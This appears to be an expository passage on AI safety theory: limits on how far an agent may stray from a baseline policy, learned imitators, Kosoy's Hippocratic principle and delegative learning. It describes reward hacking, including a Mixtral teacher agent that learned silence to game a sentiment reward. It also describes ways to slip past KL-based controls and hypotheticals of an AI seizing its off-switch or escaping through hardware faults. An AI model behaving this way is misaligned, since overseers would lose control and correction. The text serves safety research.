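The proof limits how far the agent can move from the baseline in the situations it reaches as well as the actions it takes. Let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its time that the agent spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, with later steps counting for less. Laidlaw and colleagues measure distance by the *chi-squared divergence*,

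$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_b(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_b(s,a)}.$$

For a quantilizer that makes a single choice, this is $1/q - 1$, which is 3 when it picks from the best quarter of the baseline's actions and 9 when it picks from the best tenth.

Now measure each reward in standard deviations from its average under the baseline. Call the true reward $Z$, the proxy $\tilde Z$ and their correlation $r$, and let $e = \tilde Z - rZ$ be the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't account for. Under the baseline, $e$ has an average of 0 and a variance of $1-r^2$. Its average under the agent is therefore

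$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] = \sum_{s,a}\sqrt{\mu_b}\,e\cdot\frac{\mu_\pi-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\mu_b}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_{s,a}\mu_b\,e^2}\;\sqrt{\chi^2} \;=\; \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}.$$

The middle step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a sum of products is at most the product of the square roots of the two sums of squares. The average of $e$ under the agent is also the gain in the proxy minus $r$ times the gain in the true reward, so

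$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the agent has raised the proxy by 1.5 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 3, the true reward has risen by at least 0.58 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 9, the bound is −0.38, so the agent may have done worse than the baseline. The bound guarantees an improvement only when $\chi^2$ is below 6.25. Swapping the two rewards in the proof gives another valid bound, which is $r$ times the proxy gain minus the same square root. This bound is 0.16 when $\chi^2$ is 3 and −0.6 when it is 9, and it is weaker than the published bound whenever either bound guarantees an improvement.

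The measures of distance differ greatly in how they treat rare events. Each limit below is just loose enough to allow a single choice by a quantilizer with $q$ = 10%:

| Limit on the agent | Highest possible probability of an event that the baseline causes once in a million times |
|---|---|
| KL of at most 2.3 nats | about 20% |
| $\chi^2$ of at most 9 | 0.3% |
| No action more than 10 times as likely as under the baseline | 0.001% |

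Some measures of distance work even less well than KL. Cohen and colleagues consider one, the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event. With a limit of 1%, an agent could do something 1% of the time even if the baseline would never do it.

### Why similar actions are not enough

Laidlaw and colleagues compare the states each policy visits because small differences in action can add up to large differences in the world. In their simulation of a diabetic patient, the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that usually gives slightly less insulin than the baseline looks similar at each dose, but it leaves the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

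The same could happen with the client's site visits. Suppose that each day a human manager has a 0.1% chance of persuading the client to switch permanently to written reports, and the agent a 0.2% chance. Their daily decisions differ by only about 0.0004 nats. After 400 working days, the client has stopped visiting on 33% of the manager's projects and 55% of the agent's.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this problem affects a broad family of penalties on the average difference in action probabilities, including KL and chi-squared penalties. For each penalty, they construct a task in which a policy improves its penalized score while doing worse than the baseline on the true reward. The distinction between actions and states matters less for a chatbot that gives one response to each prompt, because its actions don't lead to new situations.

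The limit on visited states has drawbacks. If the agent enters a state that the baseline never visits, $\chi^2$ is infinite and there is no guarantee, however good that state is. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct tasks in which a better policy exists but the bound never rises above zero. Someone also has to know $r$. The firm could estimate it by thoroughly inspecting a sample of the managers' warehouses and comparing the results with the clients' ratings. But if the sample contained none of the rare cases in which a pleased client has a dangerous building, the estimate would probably be too high.

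### Tests in which the true reward was known

To use this limit in training, Laidlaw and colleagues need to know how much more often the agent visits each state than the baseline does. They train a second network to tell the agent from the baseline by their states and actions. When the network does this well, its output gives the ratio between the two frequencies, and the algorithm subtracts a penalty based on that ratio from the agent's reward.

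They tested the method in the traffic and insulin simulators and in three other environments. In a simulated pandemic, the agent set the level of restrictions, and the proxy left out the political cost. In a small grid, a robot watered tomatoes, but the proxy also rewarded it for standing in a sprinkler from which every tomato seemed watered. For a chatbot, a small reward model served as the proxy and a much larger one as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better:

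| Environment | Baseline | No limit | KL penalty on actions | $\chi^2$ penalty on states and actions | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
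| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a limit, every agent did much worse than its baseline. The KL penalty prevented most of the damage, but it gave essentially no improvement over the baseline in the pandemic and insulin simulators. The $\chi^2$ penalty improved on the baseline everywhere. The gain was large for insulin and small for the pandemic, where the agent still missed most of the possible improvement.

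The chatbot result is closest to how developers use KL today, and there the difference between the KL and $\chi^2$ penalties is small. The penalties differed more in reliability when responses were compared separately with the baseline's. The worst of the five runs with a KL penalty won 12% of these comparisons, while the worst run with a $\chi^2$ penalty won 52%.

These figures somewhat overstate how well every penalty would work in practice, because each one comes from the penalty weight that gave the best *true* reward. A firm that could measure the true reward well enough to choose the weight this way would need a proxy much less. The theory suggests a weight for the $\chi^2$ penalty, based on $r$. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that this penalty worked well over a wider range of weights, which matters more than the best result to a firm that can't use the true reward to choose the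 weight.

### When the baseline is a learned copy

So far, the baseline has been the trusted policy itself. In practice, the firm would probably train a program to predict what its managers do and keep the agent close to that program. Language model developers do something similar when they use a model trained on human text as the baseline. Cohen and colleagues argue that replacing the trusted policy with a learned imitation can remove the protection.

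One reason is that KL depends on the order of the two policies. Training the imitator keeps $\mathrm{KL}(\text{manager}\,\|\,\text{imitator})$ small, and the limit keeps $\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{imitator})$ small. Together these don't guarantee that $\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{manager})$ is small, which is what the firm wants. Suppose the manager never forges an inspection certificate, but the imitator does so 0.1% of the time because it is slightly uncertain about what the manager would do. Then $\mathrm{KL}(\text{manager}\,\|\,\text{imitator})$ is only 0.001 nats. If the agent behaves exactly like the imitator, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{imitator})$ is zero but $\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{manager})$ is infinite. A quantilizer has the same weakness, because its bound would refer to the imitator's costs. With $q$ = 10%, it could forge a certificate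 1% of the time.

The imitator's uncertainty matters most in new situations. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that might be producing the manager's decisions. It gives shorter programs more weight at first, and then adjusts the weights as it sees more decisions. This method, called *Solomonoff induction*, is impossible to carry out exactly, but it is a standard model of very careful and open-minded prediction. Their argument runs as follows:

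1. Take any program that predicts the manager well, and add an instruction to it: once the site has had its first flood, do whatever earns the most reward.
2. If the instruction takes $\Delta$ bits to write, the longer program starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original.
3. Until a flood happens, both programs make the same predictions, so no record of the manager's decisions can favour one over the other.
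4. When the flood comes, the imitator therefore still gives a probability of at least $2^{-\Delta}$ to the manager becoming a pure reward maximizer.
5. An agent can turn that possibility into a certainty at a cost of at most $\Delta$ bits, or $0.69\Delta$ nats.

The agent incurs this divergence only once, however long it goes on maximizing reward. If the instruction takes 1,000 bits, the divergence is at most 693 nats, or 0.0024 nats per decision over the 288,000 decisions of one working day. The agent can also imitate the manager perfectly until the flood and use its whole divergence allowance afterwards.

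More data helps little. Once the records contain a few floods, a flood is no longer new, but some other simple event will still be new. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving car companies, which keep encountering new road conditions despite their enormous datasets.

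The theorem shows that a policy with nearly the highest possible reward exists within the limit, but not that ordinary training would find it. Whether such a policy is dangerous depends on the reward. Cohen and colleagues are most concerned with cases where an agent could get the highest reward by taking control of how people reward it.

### A teacher that learned to stay silent

Cohen and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in a real language model. They used Mixtral, an open model trained only to predict text, to write both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. They trained an agent to write the teacher's part, with Mixtral itself as the baseline. A second model scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward.

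The researchers first used a fixed penalty per nat of divergence from the baseline, as developers usually do, but could not find a value that worked. The agent ignored a low penalty once it had found a high-reward strategy, and a penalty high enough to prevent this kept it from learning anything. They therefore limited the agent's total divergence to either 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation and built the network so that it could not exceed the limit.

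The agent with a 20-nat budget learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which gave a reward of 0.5. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral itself predicted silence, so continuing used almost none. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more replies, and so more rewards, into the conversation. With 10 nats, the agent moved toward silence less consistently. Another language model compared the transcripts and preferred Mixtral's own teacher to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

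A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in probability. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly doesn't reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." They conclude that the agent was probably more than 10 nats away from real teachers while staying within 10 nats of the model that imitates those teachers. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not measure the agent's distance from real teachers.

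Cohen and colleagues also doubled the length of the conversations without changing the total KL budget. This halved the nats per token but did not make the agent behave more like the baseline. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, since more of the conversation came after the switch. They therefore advise developers to watch the total KL rather than the KL per token.

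The experiment supports the claim that an agent can push an imitator into a simple pattern that people would rarely produce, while staying statistically close to it. It doesn't test the whole theorem, in which the dangerous behaviour is simple to describe because it maximizes reward. The pattern in the experiment is silence, which is simple for unrelated reasons. The evidence also comes from one model and a few training runs, and the researchers discarded one 10-nat run in which the agent had learned too little.

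### Avoiding what the manager might never do

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the baseline rather than the measure of distance. Their new baseline is Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator, which can ask the human for help. Their rule is "Don't do anything I mightn't do", so the agent should avoid anything that, as far as the imitator knows, the manager might never do.

This imitator keeps a set of models of the manager that are still plausible given the records. It then gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of those models gives it. Suppose three plausible models disagree about what the manager will do next:

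| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order from supplier A | 50% | 40% | 45% | 40% |
| Order from supplier B | 49.9% | 60% | 54.98% | 49.9% |
| Forge a certificate | 0.1% | 0% | 0.02% | 0% |

The cautious probabilities add up to 89.9%, and in the remaining 10.1% of cases the imitator asks the manager what to do. An ordinary imitator would average the three models and give forgery a small probability, which an agent could then increase. The cautious imitator gives forgery zero probability if even one plausible model rules it out, so the agent cannot choose it.

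If a correct model of the manager is in the set, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the manager would, so any policy within a given KL distance of the imitator is also within that distance of the manager. The designers can make the chance of ever losing the correct model as small as they like by keeping less likely models in the set, provided the correct model was among those the imitator started with.

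Because of this caution, the agent sometimes refuses to act, and a person has to be available when it does. For the imitator alone, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the cubes of the probabilities of asking for help have a finite sum over all time, so the probability tends toward zero. The decline may be slow, since the result would allow a probability of one over the square root of the number of decisions so far. At that rate, after a million decisions the imitator would have asked about 2,000 times and would still be asking about once in every 1,000 decisions. The plausible models disagree most in new situations, which is also where an agent with better ideas than the manager's would be most useful.

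Nobody has yet built such an imitator for a large model, because the exact version is impossible to compute. An obvious approximation would be to train several models and take the lowest probability among them. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every important possibility. If all the models had learned from the same records and made the same mistake about forged certificates, even the lowest probability would be too high.

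## A constraint never to do worse than the user alone

An agent can stay statistically close to the manager and still leave the firm worse off than it would be without the agent. In 2021, the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed ruling this out directly. Her *Hippocratic principle* is that an AI shouldn't make things worse than they would be if its users acted alone. What counts as worse depends on what the users would expect, given their beliefs.

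Suppose the firm has an agent that satisfies the principle and is deciding whether to run it or keep looking for a better design. The firm would keep looking if it were acting on its own, so by the principle, running the agent is at least as good. The firm's beliefs may be wrong, but Kosoy thinks people should decide whether to run an AI by maximizing what they expect to get given their beliefs, because that is what acting rationally means.

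### The condition in symbols

Kosoy assumes that the user and the AI share one set of controls, such as a keyboard, and that the AI decides at each moment which of them uses it. Her condition is that for every $T$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\upsilon\sim\zeta}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{\upsilon}_u\mu_\upsilon}[V_\upsilon(T)]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_a\mu_\upsilon}[V_\upsilon(T)]\big)_+\Big]\le\epsilon.$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
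|---|---|
| $\upsilon$ | A "universe", which is one possible way that the world and the user could be |
| $\zeta$ | The probability the AI gives to each universe before it starts |
| $\mu_\upsilon$ | How the environment responds to actions in that universe |
| $\pi^\upsilon_u$ | The user's policy in that universe |
| $\pi_a$ | The AI's policy, including when it hands over the controls |
| $T$ | The event at which we measure the result, which must happen eventually under any policy |
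| $V_\upsilon(T)$ | How good the situation is at that point, from the user's point of view |
| $(x)_+$ | $x$ if it is positive, and 0 otherwise |
| $\epsilon$ | A small allowance |

The difference inside the round brackets is how much worse things turn out with the AI than with the user alone. The plus sign sets this difference to zero in any universe where the AI does better.

Suppose the agent can finish the warehouse a month early by skipping the ground survey, and thinks the client is equally likely to care more about speed or about a good floor. Compared with the manager's approach, skipping the survey is worth 10 points more if the client wants speed and 8 points less if the client wants a good floor. That is an average gain of 1 point, so a rule based on the ordinary average would allow it. But the condition averages only the shortfalls, which are 0 and 8, so the possible gain can't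 offset the possible loss. The average shortfall is 4 points, and the condition forbids skipping the survey unless the allowance is at least that large.

Ordinary luck still averages out, because the condition averages within each universe before it discards the gains. If the agent makes a sensible decision to pour concrete and frost then ruins it, that doesn't count against the agent.

The condition also has to hold for every $T$, so the agent cannot make things worse now for the sake of a later gain. The unusual steel deliveries, which only the agent could use, would violate the condition if the manager looked at the yard after the first day and thought the project was worse off.

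An AI could satisfy all this by handing every action to the user. Kosoy therefore treats the principle as a constraint within which the AI pursues the user's goals, as it estimates them, as well as it can.

### Traps, and an agent that can ask for help

The shared controls come from Kosoy's earlier work on delegative reinforcement learning, in which an agent can hand any action back to a human. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a learning agent designed to avoid irreversible mistakes. Kosoy measures the agent's performance by *regret*, the difference between its expected total reward and that of the best possible policy. A *trap* is a state after which regret must keep growing in proportion to time, whatever the agent does next.

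In her simplest example, an agent earns 1 point per step for as long as it takes action $a$. If it ever takes action $b$, it earns nothing from then on. In a second world, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in cannot find out safely, because trying the wrong action once loses it all future points. So every learning algorithm does badly in at least one of the two worlds.

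Most earlier guarantees avoid this problem by assuming there are no traps, or that the agent can start again after each attempt. Many algorithms explore by trying random actions, and Kosoy points out that such algorithms eventually enter every trap they encounter. This is unacceptable for surgery or flying a spacecraft if no simulator is accurate enough to practise in.

Her agent can instead *delegate*, which means letting a human advisor choose the next action and watching what happens. The proof makes two assumptions about the advisor. They never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every situation they have at least some small chance of taking the best action. The agent then works as follows:

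1. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses, all equally likely. Each one describes both how the environment works and how the advisor behaves.
2. It picks a hypothesis at random, according to the current probabilities, and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps.
3. Before each action, it checks that every hypothesis still on the list gives the advisor some chance of taking that action in that situation. If even one doesn't, the agent delegates.
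4. It updates the probabilities after every step and drops any hypothesis that has become too unlikely.

As long as the true hypothesis is on the list, the agent takes only actions that the advisor might take, and by assumption these are safe. The safety argument for Cohen and colleagues' cautious imitator is similar. But Kosoy's agent doesn't have to match how often the advisor takes each action. If the manager picks the best supplier only one time in ten and never picks a fraudulent one, the agent can learn to pick the best supplier every time.

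The agent also needs help on a smaller share of steps as the task gets longer. The task's effective length is roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor for later rewards. For a task 10,000 times as long, the bound on average regret per step falls by a factor of 10, while the number of delegations grows only by a factor of about 10, so the agent would delegate on a share of steps about 1,000 times smaller.

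The guarantee is still far from practical. If there are $N$ hypotheses and $|\mathcal A|$ actions, and the advisor always has a chance of more than $p$ of taking the best one, the average regret per step is at most

$$C\left(N^6\,\ln N\,\Big(\frac1p+|\mathcal A|\Big)(\bar{\mathfrak t}+1)\,(1-\gamma)\right)^{1/4},$$

where $\bar{\mathfrak t}$ reflects how costly recoverable mistakes are and $C$ is a constant that the paper doesn't specify. Suppose there are ten hypotheses and ten actions, and $p$ is 10%. Even if $C$ were 1 and recoverable mistakes cost nothing, it would take a task of about 460 billion steps to bring the bound down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that makes 288,000 decisions a day would need more than 4,000 years. The theorem shows that an agent can learn without either falling into traps or asking for help forever, but doesn't show that it could do so on a building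 site.

### A protocol for users who sometimes take risks

Real people sometimes risk disaster. Byrnes (2021), in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, gives the example of a user who plays Russian roulette once and survives. A delegative agent would take this as evidence that the game is safe, and might sign the user up to play repeatedly.

Kosoy's example of a Hippocratic AI, *Hippocratic timeline-driven learning*, is meant to handle such users. It applies to a task that either succeeds or fails. The user keeps reporting a *timeline*, a forecast of how likely they are to have succeeded or failed by various times if they continue without the AI. In an example from Byrnes, the user gives themselves a 0.01% chance of succeeding in the next hour, a 0.01% chance of failing, and a 99.98% chance of still working on the task.

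The AI could simply do whatever makes the user's forecasts most optimistic, but that would reward *corruption*, which is anything that makes the forecasts unreliable. A manager who drinks at lunch may feel more confident about the warehouse and manage it worse. Someone could also tamper with the channel through which the forecasts reach the AI. The protocol counts corruption as failure and limits how likely the AI is to cause it:

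1. At first the AI mostly delegates. It learns what the user tends to do and how the user's forecasts change afterwards.
2. It then considers short manoeuvres, lasting perhaps a day, that the user might have carried out alone. For each one, it predicts what chance of eventual success the user would report at the end.
3. It ranks these manoeuvres by that prediction and quantilizes with a fraction $\phi$, using the user's policy as the baseline.
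4. It carries out the manoeuvre only if it can show that the expected benefit is greater than the added risk. Otherwise it delegates.
5. When the manoeuvre is over, the user makes a new forecast, and the AI plans the next manoeuvre on the assumption that the user would take over afterwards.

Kosoy describes her method as starting with strong assumptions and then relaxing them. An earlier version of her work assumed that the best action is always the one the user is most likely to take. Delegative reinforcement learning assumes only that the advisor sometimes takes the best action and never enters a trap. The timeline protocol also allows for a user who might enter a trap, provided the user knows roughly how likely this is.

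### Why the forecast needs dates

The safety of a manoeuvre depends on a simple ratio. Let $\epsilon$ now be the probability that the user would become corrupted during the manoeuvre if they acted alone. By the usual quantilizer bound,

$$\text{probability of corruption with the AI} \le \frac{\epsilon}{\phi}.$$

Nobody can observe $\epsilon$ directly. But corruption counts as failure, so the chance that the user becomes corrupted today is at most their chance of failing today, which they have reported.

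Suppose the manager gives the warehouse a 30% chance of success and a 70% chance of eventual failure. If the AI knew only these figures, the best upper bound it could put on $\epsilon$ would be 70%. With $\phi$ = 5%, the limit on corruption would be 70%/5% = 1,400%, which rules out nothing. But the manager also reports that the chance of failing *today* is only 0.1%. For a one-day manoeuvre, the limit is then 0.1%/5% = 2%.

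So when the day is over and the manager says that the project's prospects have improved, the AI has good reason to believe them, because it is at least 98% likely that they are uncorrupted. If $R$ is the average chance of success the manager reports at the end of the manoeuvre, and their uncorrupted forecasts are right on average, then

$$\text{true chance of success} \ge R - \frac{\epsilon}{\phi}.$$

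If $R$ is 35%, the true chance is at least 33%, which is better than the 30% the manager had alone. If $R$ is 31%, the true chance might be as low as 29%, so the AI should let the manager carry on.

Byrnes's first summary of the protocol left out the dates, and he later corrected it. In the first version, the user is 99% confident of eventual success, so they have at most a 1% chance of doing something corrupting. The AI samples five things the user might do and takes the one that looks best, so the risk is at most 5%. Kosoy replied that this was about right, but that people usually want an AI's help with tasks they would probably fail at alone. In the corrected version, the user is 99% confident only of not failing within the next hour, and the AI chooses from what the user might do in that hour.

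### Twenty manoeuvres

Even with a limit of 2% per manoeuvre, the chance of corruption over 20 manoeuvres could reach 40% if the risks add, or 33% if they are independent. The manager alone would have had at most a 2% chance of corruption over those 20 days.

This need not violate the Hippocratic principle, which compares overall chances of success. An AI that raises the chance of success from 30% to 60% has helped, even if most of the remaining failures now come from corruption. But the calculation treats all failures as equally bad. A firm would probably much prefer an obviously unfinished warehouse to one with a hidden crack in the floor and a manager who is convinced the floor is sound.

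The limit would also be 40% for a single manoeuvre of 20 days, since the manager's own risk over that time is about 2%. With short manoeuvres, however, the AI chooses from the best 5% twenty times. To be that selective in a single choice, it would have to find a plan so good that the manager would come up with it only about once in $10^{26}$ attempts. Short manoeuvres therefore allow far more improvement for the same limit on corruption, as long as each new forecast is reliable.

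This constraint relies heavily on the manager's forecasts. In the earlier example, a hack needs 20 decisions in a row, each of which a manager would make half the time. At the start, the manager has about a one in a million chance of completing it. After ten of the decisions the chance is about one in a thousand, and after 19 it is one half. If the manager recognized the danger, their forecasts would keep getting worse and the AI would choose something else. But if the decisions looked ordinary, the manager would keep reporting a 0.1% chance of failing today, and the AI might make the last decision and complete the hack.

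Even a manager who sees the danger may misjudge its size. If the true risk is 1% a day rather than the estimated 0.1%, the limit for each manoeuvre should be 20% instead of 2%. Checking the manager's estimate would take about 3,000 working days without a failure, or roughly twelve years, and a corrupted manager might not notice a failure.

### Moves that people misjudge

One reader of Kosoy's proposal objected that the principle seems to allow superhuman performance only through states that people recognize as good, and to exclude any that look weird or frightening or that people can't evaluate. The reader gave the example of chess programs, which beat people partly by making moves that many people think are bad. The reader admitted that the example might also support Kosoy, because a program that made only moves people recognize as good could plausibly still beat any human.

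In her reply, Kosoy explains how her protocol would play chess. In each cycle, the AI looks for a short sequence of moves that leads to a position the user considers good but would need luck to reach alone. The AI repeats this throughout the game, as if the user were lucky every time. It should play much better than the user, though not as well as a program that simply tries to win. Move 37 would almost never appear, even if the user liked the resulting position, because quantilizing at 5% could raise its chance from 1 in 10,000 to at most 1 in 500.

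The reader's further worry, that people may approve of a good move for the wrong reason, is harder to dismiss. A chess player might like a move because it protects a bishop, when its real value is an attack ten moves later. In chess this is just a pleasant surprise. But if an AI is so much stronger than the user that the user misunderstands most of the moves that look best, the user's approval is weak evidence of what those moves will do.

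Kosoy accepted that picturing the user as good at evaluating and bad at searching is too simple. She suggested picturing a user who is good at both but lacks information the AI has, perhaps because the AI can run an enormous calculation. A chess player can know that a move is good without understanding why, if they know a program found it by searching every possible continuation. In chess, exhaustive search would settle the question in principle, but a manager has no comparable reason to trust a bizarre payment schedule. The reader agreed that this was a better picture of the user, but still wouldn't want an AI to rely on it when working out the reader's values.

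The discussion then turned to an AI that thinks it should turn off the stars until the universe is colder. If people ban anything frightening, the AI might look for a way to turn off the stars without frightening anyone. Kosoy answered that if the user would almost never decide to do this, a quantilizer would almost never do it either. The reader countered that the AI could turn off the stars through many small actions that each look ordinary.

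This would be a serious problem if the AI used each manoeuvre to pursue a long-term goal. Kosoy explained that the AI chooses each manoeuvre only for the evaluation the user will give when it ends. The reader accepted this but noted that much then depends on the evaluations. MONA removes the incentive for long plans in a similar way and also relies on an overseer's judgement of each step.

Kosoy concedes that the AI might not be competitive with an unaligned AI without this constraint, but says it might still be good enough. She calls limiting it to what the user might do "the price of safety". She offers quantilizing only as proof that the constraint leaves room for improvement. If the AI could assume more about the user, for example that they are nearly rational, it might find a better strategy that still satisfies the constraint.

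### Whether safety can follow from good performance

Kosoy argues that the principle would also make an AI accept changes to itself, a property that researchers call *corrigibility*. If the firm wanted to replace the agent's software with something better, the agent could resist only with a strategy that the user might plausibly have followed and that ends with the user making a favourable forecast. Kosoy thinks such a strategy is unlikely to exist. The argument assumes that the agent's information about the user's behaviour and preferences is reliable, though it can be incomplete.

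Byrnes is suspicious of this kind of argument, where someone proves that an AI will score well on some objective and concludes that it won't seize control of its off-switch because doing so would lower the score. Whenever he thinks about how a very capable AI might really work, making it provably corrigible seems extremely hard to him, so he suspects that the difficult part has been "swept under the rug".

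Kosoy compares her approach to cryptography. If a function is hard to invert, cryptographers can prove that a protocol is secure against every attack within their model, without listing the attacks. This is a fair reply to the complaint that the argument is too easy, because such proofs take a lot of work. But many people have spent decades trying to break the functions that cryptographers rely on, and the assumption that a manager can tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk has nothing like that support.

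Byrnes has a more specific worry about the part of the AI that makes predictions. Under the protocol, the AI has to predict what the user will do and how they will later judge it. He accepts that the system would be safe if both predictions were accurate and the AI could affect the world only through its intended outputs. But to predict that the user will write down a new idea about AI safety, the AI has to come up with the same idea and work out what follows from it. He doubts that a program could do that just by adjusting the probabilities of a list of hypotheses. It would probably have to set itself subgoals, plan its own thinking and learn which lines of thought are useful. While trying to understand something better, a system like that might decide that taking control of its off-switch would help.

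If so, nobody could prove that the AI predicts well without first solving the problems the proof was supposed to avoid. Kosoy agrees that an AI may need to learn how to think in this way, and says she is trying to describe it mathematically. She also says her framework already covers predictors with aims of their own, as harmful hypotheses on the AI's list. She sees the guarantee as a standard that any sensible learning algorithm should meet, whatever happens inside it, but admits that we understand deep learning too poorly to prove much about it. The disagreement is therefore about how hard it will be to prove such guarantees for the systems people actually build.

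The condition about intended outputs is also hard to meet, because an AI might exploit a fault in the computer that runs it to send messages over the internet. Kosoy has suggested running the AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. Byrnes notes that this is extremely slow.

The guarantees for delegative reinforcement learning also assume that the AI's hypotheses include the true one. As Byrnes explains, this is impossible in the real world, partly because a complete description of the world would have to include the computer that runs the AI. Kosoy and Alex Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism* to deal with this. It represents a hypothesis as a set of probability distributions, so a hypothesis can describe some things and leave others open. For example, a hypothesis about building sites could describe how concrete hardens without specifying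 next year's steel prices. Kosoy and Appel have since worked on regret bounds for such hypotheses.

Kosoy's later proposals aim to do more than leave the user no worse off. Her overview *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) presents *Physicalist Superimitation*, a hypothetical protocol based on infra-Bayesianism and meant to learn the user's values reliably and act on them. She has also said she hopes to build a superintelligent AI using a more recent plan, *computational superimitation*, but only after developing the theory much further and testing its assumptions on scaled-down models.
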